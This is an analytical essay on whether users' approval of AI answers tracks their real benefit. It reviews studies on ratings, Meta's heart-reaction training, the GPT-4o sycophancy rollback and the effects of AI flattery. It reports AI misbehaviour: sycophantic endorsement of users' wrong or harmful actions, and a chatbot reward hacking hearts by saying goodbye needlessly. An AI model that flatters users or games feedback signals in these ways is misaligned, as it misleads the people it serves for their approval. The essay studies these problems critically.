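An outsider can sometimes judge better than the person concerned. A patient with a cold may want antibiotics, but a doctor is right to refuse them because they don't work against viruses. A pupil may prefer a tutor who gives the answer, but a teacher knows that working through the problem will help more in the exam. Both professionals have seen how similar choices turned out for many other people. They also have less reason to want a particular answer to be true. The rater shares this second advantage, because response A's praise isn't about the rater, while the café user may have dreamed of the café for years.

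These are good reasons to take some outsiders' judgments seriously even when users disagree with them. But a doctor who works as a rater reads two answers to a one-sentence message from a stranger. The doctor has medical knowledge but can't question the patient or see them again if the treatment fails.

*Safe for Whom?* includes a case in which advice that looks sensible could harm the user. The user asks how to lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan. The response gives general advice, including eating a little less, weighing oneself once or twice a week and measuring one's waist. A dietitian who saw only the question might well approve. But the user's profile describes a 17-year-old who has recently regained weight after anorexia, for whom this kind of tracking could trigger a relapse. The response does tell people with a history of disordered eating to consult a professional,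 but only at the end.

Experts are also better at judging how a user can reach a goal than how much that goal matters to the user. Even an accountant who knows about the building can't weigh income against independence for the café user unless the user has said how much income they would give up. Otherwise, the accountant can only rely on their own attitude to risk, which may be more cautious than the user's.

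Even an expert with the right information may answer the wrong question. An accountant who thinks the task is to pick the better-written response may choose A for its style. Developers can reduce this problem by telling raters to judge the user's interest and spelling out what that involves. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), pairs of people used detailed written criteria to decide whether a response broke a design requirement, such as a rule against excessive praise. They agreed on 86.7% of 180 cases. InstructGPT's raters agreed less often, about 73% of the time, but that may be because a yes-or-no question about a single response is easier. Agreement also doesn't show that the criteria identify what helps users.

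A rater's choice is therefore good evidence of benefit when the rater understands the subject, knows the facts about the user that could change the answer, and is trying to judge what would help that user. Raters need to know almost nothing about the user to judge proofreading, but a great deal to judge financial advice. A more direct test of expert raters would have experts and users choose between the same responses, then check whose choices turned out better for the users.

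Developers could ask raters to name any fact about the user that would reverse their choice. A careful rater who preferred response B to a café plan might write "whether they pay rent". The developer could then ask users that question, or train the assistant to ask it, instead of treating B as the right response for everyone who sends the same plan.

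## What users say they want and what their behaviour shows

A developer who wants to know whether the café user would prefer the warning about rent could ask them or watch what they do with each response. Either way, no rater has to guess what a stranger wants. But people can describe their wishes badly or behave in ways they later regret.

### Stated priorities and later ratings

The PRISM dataset records both what people said they wanted from an AI and how the same people scored AI models' answers. Participants first rated, from 0 to 100, how important various qualities in an AI were to them, such as giving "factual and informative responses". Most then held about six conversations. In each one, up to four models answered the participant's opening message, and the participant scored every answer from 1 to 100.

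Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared these priorities with the scores that 1,396 participants gave to 29,347 answers. The priorities covered seven qualities: factuality, helpfulness, fluency, safety, creativity, range of viewpoints, and fit with the participant's own values. Participants tended to say that nearly everything mattered, with helpfulness, factuality and fluency all averaging between 86 and 90, so the researchers looked mainly at which qualities each person placed above the others.

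They also needed to measure how much of each quality an answer had. One method was to count features of the text, such as numbers and capitalised words as a stand-in for factual content, or cautionary phrases as a stand-in for safety. People who gave a quality higher priority did not, on average, reward its stand-in any more than other people did.

Another method used participants' own ratings of how well their favourite answer in each conversation did on each quality. The researchers averaged these ratings to give each of the 21 models a reputation for factuality, creativity and other qualities. They built the reputations from half of the participants and tested them on the other half, so that nobody's own ratings could create a match between their preferences and a model's reputation. With this method, people who cared relatively more about a quality did give higher scores to models with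 a reputation for it.

When a participant's priority for a quality was one standard deviation higher, the credit they gave for it rose by an average of 0.85 rating points if the quality was measured by models' reputations, and by 0.00 if it was measured by text counts. The effect disappeared when the researchers paired each priority with the reputation for a different quality, so it doesn't just reflect a general liking for good models. But a reputation applies to a whole model, so it doesn't show whether one answer is more factual than another.

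The text counts may have failed because they were poor measures. Answers with more numbers and names seemed barely more factual to participants, so the mismatch doesn't show that people don't know what they want. The match with reputations is also limited, because it relies on perceived factuality rather than accuracy. Participants thought longer answers were more factual and informative, but the researchers did not check whether they were correct. A café user who says that honesty matters most may therefore reward an assistant that only seems honest.

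Length was more strongly associated with scores than any other feature the researchers measured, although the survey never asked about it. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rivals scored 5.56 points higher, other measured features being equal. Participants' rankings of the seven qualities did not predict how much they rewarded length, but those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations rewarded it less in later ones. The researchers found these requests with a simple set of rules that probably caught only about a fifth of them, so better detection might reveal more.

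A developer could therefore learn more from asking "Do you want short answers?" than from asking how much someone values helpfulness, but the practical gain was tiny. A general model that ignored individual differences correctly predicted which response a participant preferred in 65.8% of pairs. Adding stated priorities didn't detectably improve this, and adding comments improved it by 0.13 percentage points. A better general model, still without any personal information, improved it by 1.11 points.

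Users differ in what they want. On the scale Chen and colleagues used, people's preference for longer answers averaged 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If these preferences are normally distributed, about one person in eleven prefers shorter answers, other things being equal. Six conversations are too few to reliably identify someone who does. The participants were crowdworkers talking to models from 2023, and users with a real problem might describe their needs more carefully.

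### Written instructions and observed choices

People often give an assistant instructions instead of rating a list of qualities. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) tested whether an AI could act better on a person's behalf after reading their instructions or after seeing their choices.

In one study, 267 US adults recruited online made 13 choices, each between two lotteries whose possible payments and probabilities were shown. With those choices still on screen, they wrote instructions for an AI that would make similar choices for them. They then made 13 new choices. One of the new lotteries, picked sometimes by the participant and sometimes by the AI, determined a cash bonus, so participants had a reason to choose carefully and write clearly.

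The researchers gave different information to copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and counted how often each copy predicted the new choices.

| What the AI knew about the person | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| An AI-written description of their 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

Knowing a user's instructions improved on knowing nothing by six points, and knowing their choices improved on it by nine. Two choices were enough to match the instructions if they came from the harder questions. Easy questions revealed little about the individual because nearly everyone would pick the same option.

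The AI-written descriptions show that a written description can contain most of the relevant information. Participants averaged 239 characters, while Claude wrote 1,546 about the same choices. People also had preferences that are difficult to put into a rule. For example, someone may prefer a guaranteed small prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller one. The second pair divides both probabilities by four, so standard theory predicts that the person will prefer the same prize both times. With each additional reversal of this general type, accuracy was 4.1 points lower for the AI that had instructions and 2.6 points lower for the AI that had choices.

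Many participants didn't know which method suited them. Choices worked better for 46% of participants, instructions worked better for 28%, and there was no difference for the rest. When asked to pick one of the two AIs to act for them, 56% of those for whom the choice mattered picked the better one, which is not reliably different from chance. Most participants picked the AI they expected to do at least as well as the other, so poor picks came mainly from wrong expectations.

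These findings may not extend to advice. A lottery choice nearly meets Hausman and McPherson's conditions for trusting preferences, because the chooser can see every outcome and has their own money at stake, whereas the café user can't see that the money runs out in month five. The lotteries were also simple enough that a standard economic model, which describes each person's attitude to risk with one number, predicted 75% of the new choices. An assistant couldn't use a single number to work out how to advise someone about leaving a job, and few users have made thirteen similar decisions from which it could learn.

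Ellis and Huang also judged the AI by whether it matched what the person chose later. If someone made the same mistake in both rounds, an AI that repeated the mistake got credit. They acknowledge that stated and revealed preferences might diverge when people favour immediate rewards over what they want in the long run, and that it is then unclear which to trust. If the café user has always picked encouraging answers but writes "tell me if the numbers don't work", the instruction is a better guide than the history.

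When assistants had information about both a user's written instructions and their behaviour, and the two led to different predictions, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, 49% of the time. A user's instructions may therefore influence one company's assistant more than another's.

### Training on heart reactions

Developers can collect data on behaviour on a far larger scale than lottery choices. Users of Meta's chatbot can press and hold a response to add a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe training a model to earn more of these reactions.

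About one response in a thousand receives a heart. The researchers collected a million responses from real conversations and raised the share with hearts to 10% so that the reward model had enough of them to learn from. They trained the model to estimate the probability that a response would receive a heart, given up to ten earlier turns of conversation. Each example contains one response, with no alternative to compare it with. A response without a heart counts as a negative example even if the user liked it but didn't react.

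To test the reward model, the researchers looked back at ten updates to the chatbot, none of which Meta had trained to attract hearts. They used the model to score each version's answers to the same 10,000 prompts, then compared the average score with the change in hearts when real users tried that version. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten updates, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.80 to 0.99, but even the low end would be a strong correlation.

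The correlation uses averages for whole versions of the chatbot, so it doesn't measure how well the reward model could predict which café response a particular user would like. It also shows only that the score predicts hearts, much as Bai and colleagues' calibration test showed only that their score predicted raters' choices.

Han and colleagues justify using hearts partly by their link with retention. They counted a new user as retained if the user was still active 8 to 14 days after first using the chatbot. Users who gave hearts to a 10-percentage-point larger share of their first day's responses had 8% higher odds of being retained, after allowing for factors such as how many prompts they had sent. For someone with a 50% chance of staying, that would mean about 52%. Thumbs-up ratings had a slightly weaker link. People who already like a chatbot are probably more likely both to react to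 it and to come back, so getting users to give more hearts might not make them stay.

The researchers next trained two new versions of the chatbot using the heart score together with scores for helpfulness and safety, and compared them with a version trained without the heart score. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts in training | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
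|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts are rare, so a 28% increase means going from about 1,000 to about 1,280 hearts per million responses. The 9.7% increase is uncertain, with a margin of error from under 1% to about 19%.

Users often give a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The version with the heaviest weight on hearts learned to say goodbye even when users weren't ending the conversation. In one conversation it did so repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to encourage.

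Both new versions also ended about half as many responses with a follow-up question. Many were probably filler, such as "How can I help you further?", and losing them would do little harm. But training that discourages questions could also remove those the AI needs to ask, such as whether a user who wants advice about a café pays rent.

The most visible change was a more cheerful tone. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Han and colleagues warn that, used alone, the reward model "would over-weight a narrow dimension mainly capturing positive tone". It was also poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual responses and sometimes penalised appropriate refusals. They recommend using it only alongside checks of helpfulness, factuality and safety.

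The helpfulness score came from a reward model trained on annotators' comparisons, so users' approval rose while annotators' predicted approval fell. The annotators may have undervalued warmth. Someone who wants company gets much of the benefit from a kind reply, and that person's heart reaction could be better evidence of benefit than an annotator's judgment. For the café plan, a heart on response A would show little more than that the user enjoyed reading it. A developer needs to know what the user wanted before deciding which signal to give more weight.

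### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI found that favourable reactions from its users had misled it. The company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. In its public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that the update was "overly flattering or agreeable" and that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

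OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as an extra reward signal, and had changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

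That was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment separating the effects of the changes. The thumbs data could have done less harm in a different mixture. OpenAI still considers such ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was "slightly off", but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process. It chose to follow the users' approval over the testers' impressions. After the release, the company found that the model was validating doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions.

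OpenAI's initial remedy was to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but there is reason to doubt that this would be enough. Four OpenAI employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), for the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, that users in the trial preferred the new version's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. Return visits look like a longer-term measure than a thumbs-up, yet they too favoured the sycophantic model. A longer trial might have produced a different result, but replacing thumbs ratings with return visits would not have stopped this release.

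After the release, users' complaints were more informative than their clicks had been, because users can say in a complaint what is wrong, whereas a thumbs-down leaves the developer to guess. People quickly objected to the flattery in public. One mocked it by asking whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". However, the people who complained were not a representative sample. A user with a sincere plan for a café might have welcomed the same reply without realising there was anything to complain about.

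The better of two versions, like the better of two responses, may still not be good enough. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to a version from March, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too sycophantic.

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI wrote that it cares more about whether users accomplish what they came to do than about time spent. It also tracks how regularly people come back, which it still takes as a sign that they find ChatGPT useful. That inference is reasonable for a spelling checker, which people would abandon if it didn't work, but weaker for an adviser whose mistakes take months to appear.

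### When more use is worth less

Users' behaviour can mislead a developer even about what they want, let alone about what is good for them. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares an online platform to the host of a party. A guest eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps, so the host refills it, although the guest was hoping that someone would take it away. If the bowl had contained salad, refilling it might have been the right decision.

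They develop this idea into a mathematical model of someone using a feed of posts or videos. The person has an impulsive side, which reacts to the current item, and a reflective side, which considers whether the session is worthwhile. Four quantities matter:

- $v$ is the average value of an item to the reflective side while it is still interested.
- $W$ is the value of what the person could otherwise do with the time that an item takes.
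- $q$ is the probability, after each item, that the reflective side still has something to gain from the next one.
- $p$ is the probability that an item tempts the impulsive side to continue, whatever the reflective side wants. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness", from the British word for food that makes people want more.

The person gains from an average of $1/(1-q)$ items, each worth $v - W$ after subtracting the value of the lost time. Impulse then keeps them for an average of $p/(1-p)$ further items, each of which costs $W$ and gives nothing back. The expected value of a session is therefore

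$$\frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

and its expected length is

$$\frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The person's reflective side decides whether to start a session. If the expected value is negative, the person stays away, and the session's length and value are both zero.

The table shows how this might apply to an assistant, with each response treated as an item and $W$ set at 1. The values of $v$, $p$ and $q$ are invented.

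| Assistant | $v$ | $q$ | $p$ | Average length (responses) | Value of session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Stays useful for longer | 3 | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Harder to put down | 3 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 4 | 2 |
| Even harder to put down | 3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Spreads thin help over more responses | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |

Two of the changes lengthen a session from two responses to four, but one doubles the session's value to the user and the other halves it. A developer who recorded only session length could not tell the two changes apart.

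If the developer kept making the assistant harder to put down, sessions would lengthen until they averaged six responses and were worth nothing to the user. If $p$ rose above 0.8, the user would stop coming, so the developer would see use grow steadily and then abruptly collapse. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the only thing that changes is how hard the content is to put down, the content that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with no net benefit.

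In the last row of the table, the user stays because the job isn't finished, not on impulse, as when someone has to watch a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. An assistant that revealed one café cost per message could produce the same effect. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the content with the longest sessions is worth less to users than the best available content, it must either be more moreish or hold people's interest for longer with less value per item.

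Session length can also be a good guide to value. Kleinberg and colleagues show that maximising it comes close to maximising value when no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. Moreish content can be worthwhile too, since people often enjoy what tempts them. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore advise developers to find out what kind of content they have before deciding how far to trust the time people spend on it.

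The model was designed for feeds, where the next item appears without any effort from the user. Someone talking to an assistant normally has to type another message, which gives them a moment to stop. An offer such as "Shall I draft the menu?" makes continuing easier, though it may also be what the user needs next. The model is theoretical and includes no estimate of how often people continue with an assistant against their better judgment. Work by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab associated extended daily use of ChatGPT with worse outcomes, but it doesn't establish which caused the other.

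In the model, the reflective side's preferences also count as the person's real ones. Infante and colleagues criticise the search for an inner rational agent, and their criticism applies here. Someone who stays up late talking to an assistant may later judge that the conversation was worth the lost sleep, so the developer can't assume that every unplanned hour was a mistake.

Asking users could settle some of these cases. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest surveying people about how satisfied they were with a session, or how much time they had wanted to spend, and comparing the answers with how long they stayed. In the example, users of the assistant that stays useful for longer would say they wanted about four responses and received four, while users of the one that is harder to put down would say they wanted two. A fairly small survey could help a developer interpret a large amount of behavioural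 data.

In this model, return visits are better evidence than session length, because the reflective side decides whether to come back. But the model assumes that people correctly estimate how much they will gain from a visit. The café user still doesn't know about the rent, so they may decide after careful thought to return every evening, stay as long as they intended and report complete satisfaction.

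## Whether users' approval tracks their own good

Premise 4 is that what the user would approve of is what benefits the user. It fails for the café user who comes back every evening fully satisfied, but we can tell only because we know about the rent. To find out how often real users are in the same position, researchers need a measure of benefit other than how pleased users are. Programming offers a good one, because researchers can time the work and run tests to check whether it got done. For personal advice, they have used less direct measures, such as people's willingness to apologise or their answers to a well-being questionnaire.

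### Programmers against the clock

In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 people, mostly computer science students, 35 minutes to complete as many coding tasks as they could. Some worked without AI, and the others had one of seven models, which either suggested code as they typed or answered questions in a chat window. A task counted as complete when the code passed hidden tests. The models are now far out of date, so the task times are mainly of historical interest, but the study is still useful for comparing users' approval with their results.

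Participants without AI took an average of 400 seconds per task. Those with CodeLlama-34b, a coding model from Meta, were 64 seconds faster, and those with the smaller CodeLlama-7b were 10 seconds slower. Yet participants accepted 9% of the smaller model's suggestions and only 5% of the larger one's, so a developer who chose between the two by acceptance rate would have picked the one that slowed people down. Participants also rated the smaller model more helpful, at 4.2 out of 10 against 3.3.

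The evidence for this reversal is weak, however, because the gap between 5% and 9% and the 64-second saving could both easily be due to chance. The difference in speed is clearer among people who used the chat window, where those with the larger model finished tasks 22.8% faster than those with the smaller one (the margin of error runs from about 3% to 39%). They copied code from nearly the same share of replies, 27% with the larger model and 29% with the smaller. Copying rates therefore didn't reflect a real difference in speed, but they didn't clearly favour the worse model either. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had both the highest acceptance rate (15%) and the largest time saving (78 seconds), so choosing by acceptance rate would have picked the faster model in two of the three possible pairings.

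The comparison of chat with automatic suggestions gives firmer evidence of a mismatch. Participants rated chat significantly more helpful, although they performed about equally well with both.

Participants' comments suggest why they disliked CodeLlama-34b. Of those who commented on its automatic suggestions, 54% complained that it lacked context, and some said that it wrote in the wrong programming language. Its chat replies took about ten seconds, twice as long as the other models' replies, though this didn't measurably slow anyone's work. But a programmer who would rather spend another minute on a task than deal with a stream of irrelevant suggestions isn't making a mistake by rejecting them, and such disapproval may reflect a drawback that task time doesn't measure.

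Acceptance is also a very early sign of approval. Programmers often accept a suggestion just to see it properly laid out, then delete it. Mozannar and colleagues checked whether accepted code was still there after 15, 30 and 60 seconds. Suggestions from CodeLlama-34b lasted better than those from CodeLlama-7b, which fits the difference in speed. The programmers' behaviour became more informative within a minute, whereas the café user's would take until month five.

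### Being told that you were right

Personal conflicts can't be judged by a hidden set of tests, so *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models' verdicts with other people's. The researchers counted how often 11 models explicitly endorsed something the user had done or planned to do. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts where the community had ruled against the poster. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time. They also endorsed 47% of statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

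The paper reports that, across all the material, AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This appears to be an average of percentage-point gaps, since a relative increase can't be calculated for the Reddit posts, where the human figure is zero by design. The counts also exclude replies that took no explicit position. For general requests for advice, this left only 885 of a typical model's 3,027 replies, so the models were very agreeable when they took a side but often took none.

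Agreement with a user is sometimes deserved, so the researchers also ran three experiments with 2,405 people to measure its effects. In two experiments, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised that person's behaviour. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a version of GPT-4o. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after an endorsing reply than after a critical one, on scales from 1 to 7 (0 to 7 for trust).

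| Measure | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, source varied (801 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Likelihood of asking it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

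Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. About 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

These experiments had no neutral condition, so despite the paper's title, they don't show that flattery made anyone less willing to apologise than getting no advice would have. According to the paper's 2025 preprint, the researchers told the critical version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". This criticism could have made people more willing to apologise, which would explain some or all of the gap. Participants may also have preferred endorsement to a scolding without preferring it to a balanced answer. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the missing baseline and explain that people often took supposedly neutral replies as endorsement.

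It is also unclear how much the apologies would have benefited the users themselves. An apology is partly for the other person, though most people also want their friendships to survive. In the real conflicts, nobody established who was at fault, and the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous situations. Someone whose friend had treated them badly might be better off not apologising. In the imagined conflicts, the Reddit verdict is some evidence that the endorsing reply was wrong, but the participants had no friendship at stake.

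The experiments are more informative about approval itself. In the imagined conflicts, people gave higher ratings to the reply that the crowd would have rejected. They apparently didn't see it as flattery, because they described the AI as "objective" or "fair" about as often when it endorsed them as when it criticised them. Approval also varied for reasons unrelated to a reply's effect on people's judgment. When the researchers said that a reply came from a human instead of an AI, participants rated the same text 0.64 points higher in quality, but it didn't influence their view of the conflict any more.

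None of this means that AI advice is generally worse than a crowd's. In *When AI Gives Advice*, which reports two studies with 210 participants, experts ranked AI advice above the most popular Reddit replies, both overall and for effectiveness. But the experts' rankings don't show what happened to people who took the advice.

### Following the advice

For *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 UK adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 95% answered questions about their well-being and whether they had followed the AI's advice.

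Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, as did 62% of those with the most serious problems. Following advice is a stronger sign of approval than a thumbs-up, because it takes effort and can have consequences. However, the people who had discussed a problem ended up with no greater well-being than those who had chatted about hobbies. Their well-being was lower immediately after the conversation, perhaps because they had just spent 20 minutes thinking about something that troubled them.

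The trial can't show whether participants who followed the advice were better off than if they had ignored it, because the researchers randomly assigned the topic of conversation but participants chose whether to follow the advice. In the control group, 59.5% also said that they had followed advice from the AI, so some of that advice must have been about hobbies. A general well-being questionnaire might also miss a narrow benefit, such as a better job application. And because software replaced any reply that it flagged as harmful, the trial provides little evidence about what happens when people follow bad advice.

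One comparison in the trial is more favourable to premise 4. When GPT-4o had personal details about the participants, 77.7% followed its advice, compared with 73.6% when it did not, and participants who got the personalised version later reported higher well-being. Here, the advice people were more willing to follow also seems to have been somewhat better for them, or at least to have left them feeling better.

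Whether people follow AI advice depends partly on what it says. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment that varied how well an AI justified its moral advice, and people seldom adopted the badly justified advice. A user planning a café might similarly reject an encouraging answer that gave no reasons. But if the user hasn't noticed that rent was left out, the reasons for an encouraging answer can seem sound.

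### Liking a companion for a month

A single conversation can't show how approval changes as people get used to an assistant. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 UK adults talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation.

The researchers made five versions of a Meta model, from cold and formal to very warm. They used a steering vector, a pattern of numbers that they added to or subtracted from the model's internal activity, to increase or reduce its relationship-seeking behavior toward the user. The warm versions joked, expressed simulated emotions and claimed to have had experiences of their own. Participants did not choose a version, so differences between the groups are unlikely to arise from warm chatbots attracting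 a different kind of person. The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones over the month, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Participants' rating | Warm versions minus cold versions |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (no reliable difference) |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
| Reliance on the AI | +2.7 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |

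People found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. They had gradually tired of the warm versions and grown fonder of the cold ones. A developer who relied on first impressions would have overestimated the lasting appeal of warmth nearly threefold. People also liked moderate warmth more than extreme warmth.

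Participants grew more attached even as their liking declined. They became sadder each week about conversations ending, especially with the warm versions, and those who had used these versions were more interested in seeking AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation between "liking" an experience and "wanting" more of it. The sadness rose mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose their daily conversations, so it may partly be a response to the study ending. But participants also felt less understood over the month, which we would not expect from a deepening friendship.

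Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to participants' psychological and social health. That is not evidence of harm. The participants were also a cross-section of adults, not lonely people seeking company. A pleasant ten minutes may be good for someone even if it doesn't change their answers to a questionnaire about their life. On that view, the early ratings tracked a benefit that faded with use.

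In the month-long comparison of warm and cold versions, helpfulness ratings stayed fairly stable, and warmth did not raise them. Asking users how helpful an assistant was might therefore reward charm less than asking how much they enjoyed using it. But asking about helpfulness would not protect the café user, who would sincerely call response A helpful.

### Approval and regret in real conversations

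Both trials put people into conversations that they might not have started themselves. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues instead analysed existing conversations with Claude. They looked for conversations that could lead to "disempowerment", by which they mean users holding false beliefs, making value judgments that aren't really their own, or acting in ways that don't fit their values. For example, Claude might confirm a user's belief that colleagues are conspiring against them, declare a user's partner toxic, or write a breakup message that the user sends unchanged.

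An AI classifier rated 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Severe potential for false beliefs was the most common severe rating, given to 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three outcomes appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, much higher than average, and in less than 1% of those about software development.

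The researchers classified over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three outcomes received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. This pattern held across subjects, so differences in how generously people rate, such as between those who discuss relationships and those who write software, don't fully explain it.

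When there were signs that the harm had actually occurred, approval remained above average among users who had adopted false beliefs, but fell well below average among those who had acted against their values or made judgments that weren't their own. Part of this contrast follows from how the researchers identified harm. They often recognised a misguided action by the user's regret, as when someone sent a message that Claude had drafted and then wrote "it wasn't me". A person who has just said this is unlikely to give a thumbs-up. Users with false beliefs had typically accepted the belief and acted on it, and they usually expressed no regret because they still thought they were right.

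These ratings can't show that users prefer harmful answers to good ones, because users rated whole conversations and never saw what Claude might have said instead. Someone who gave a thumbs-up to a drafted message may have been grateful for the clear writing, and might have liked a more cautious draft just as much. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't.

The classifier had to judge from a transcript whether an answer could distort a person's values, which are hard to infer from a few messages. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels. A classifier could reach that figure while often confusing "mild" with "moderate", and the researchers' cutoff fell between those two levels.

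The researchers also tested whether training would encourage disempowering answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to provoke them, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 give 32 answers to each, and used a standard preference model, or reward model, to pick the best. Picking from more answers didn't substantially change the share of disempowering ones. The preference model therefore seems to have favoured these answers less than users' ratings would suggest, but it didn't select against them either. Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, so it reflects more than users' satisfaction.

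That result is also uncertain. The prompts were artificial, and the AI grader that identified disempowering answers was noisy. It sometimes classified similar answers differently, in some cases because one added something like "but you know best" to identical advice. Random errors like these would make a preference in either direction harder to detect.

### How much a thumbs-up should change our minds

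Approval is useful evidence only if people approve of helpful answers more often than harmful ones. Suppose that an assistant gives equal numbers of each, that users approve of a share $h$ of the helpful answers, and that they approve of a share $d$ of the harmful ones. The probability that an approved answer is helpful is then

$$P(\text{helpful} \mid \text{approved}) = \frac{h}{h+d}$$

The table gives three invented cases. Before the user reacts, the probability is 50% in each.

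| Case | Helpful answers approved ($h$) | Harmful answers approved ($d$) | Chance that an approved answer is helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| User can see the harm | 90% | 20% | 82% |
| User can't see the harm | 90% | 80% | 53% |
| Harmful answers are more pleasant | 80% | 90% | 47% |

A program that crashes as soon as the user runs it belongs in the top row. A business plan that omits rent belongs in the middle row, or in the bottom row if the omission makes the answer more cheerful. The experiments on personal conflicts suggest that cases in the bottom row can occur, since people gave higher ratings to replies that the crowd would have rejected. But the quality ratings differed by less than one point on a seven-point scale, so we should not assume that approval usually misleads this badly.

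Most answers may be helpful, and if so, approved answers will usually be helpful too. If 95% of answers are helpful and the bottom row applies, an approved answer has about a 94% chance of being helpful. Users can therefore be right to like their assistant even when their thumbs-ups are useless for choosing between two versions of it. OpenAI had to choose between two versions when it released the flattering update to GPT-4o.

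### Whether discounting approval is paternalistic

The people in these studies were adults who knew what they liked, and it can seem arrogant for researchers to decide they should have liked something else. Many people ask for a direct answer because they want one. Patients often let a doctor choose their treatment, and a person exhausted by a decision may sensibly leave it to someone they trust. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to others isn't harmful in itself, and that their results could reflect "a robust human desire to defer".

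The objection applies especially to Sharma and colleagues' own measure. Their grader could count an answer as disempowering because it directly answered a question about values, and favour one that refused or sent the user back to their own values. Someone who asks "Should I forgive my brother?" may know that the reply is only an opinion and find it useful to have one to argue with. A refusal would frustrate them for good reason. Some of the extra approval for supposedly disempowering answers may therefore reflect real benefit. Sharma and colleagues also warn that an AI which replaces a user's values with its own can disempower that user, even if the intentions are good. A developer who trained an assistant to steer people towards an approved idea of the good life would be replacing users' values in this way.

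But a developer can doubt that approval is good evidence without taking any decision away from the user. The café user is still free to open the café after reading response B. Response A leaves them formally just as free, but without a fact they need to choose well. Approving of an encouraging answer doesn't mean they approved of losing their savings, so withholding the warning would be a poor way to respect their choice.

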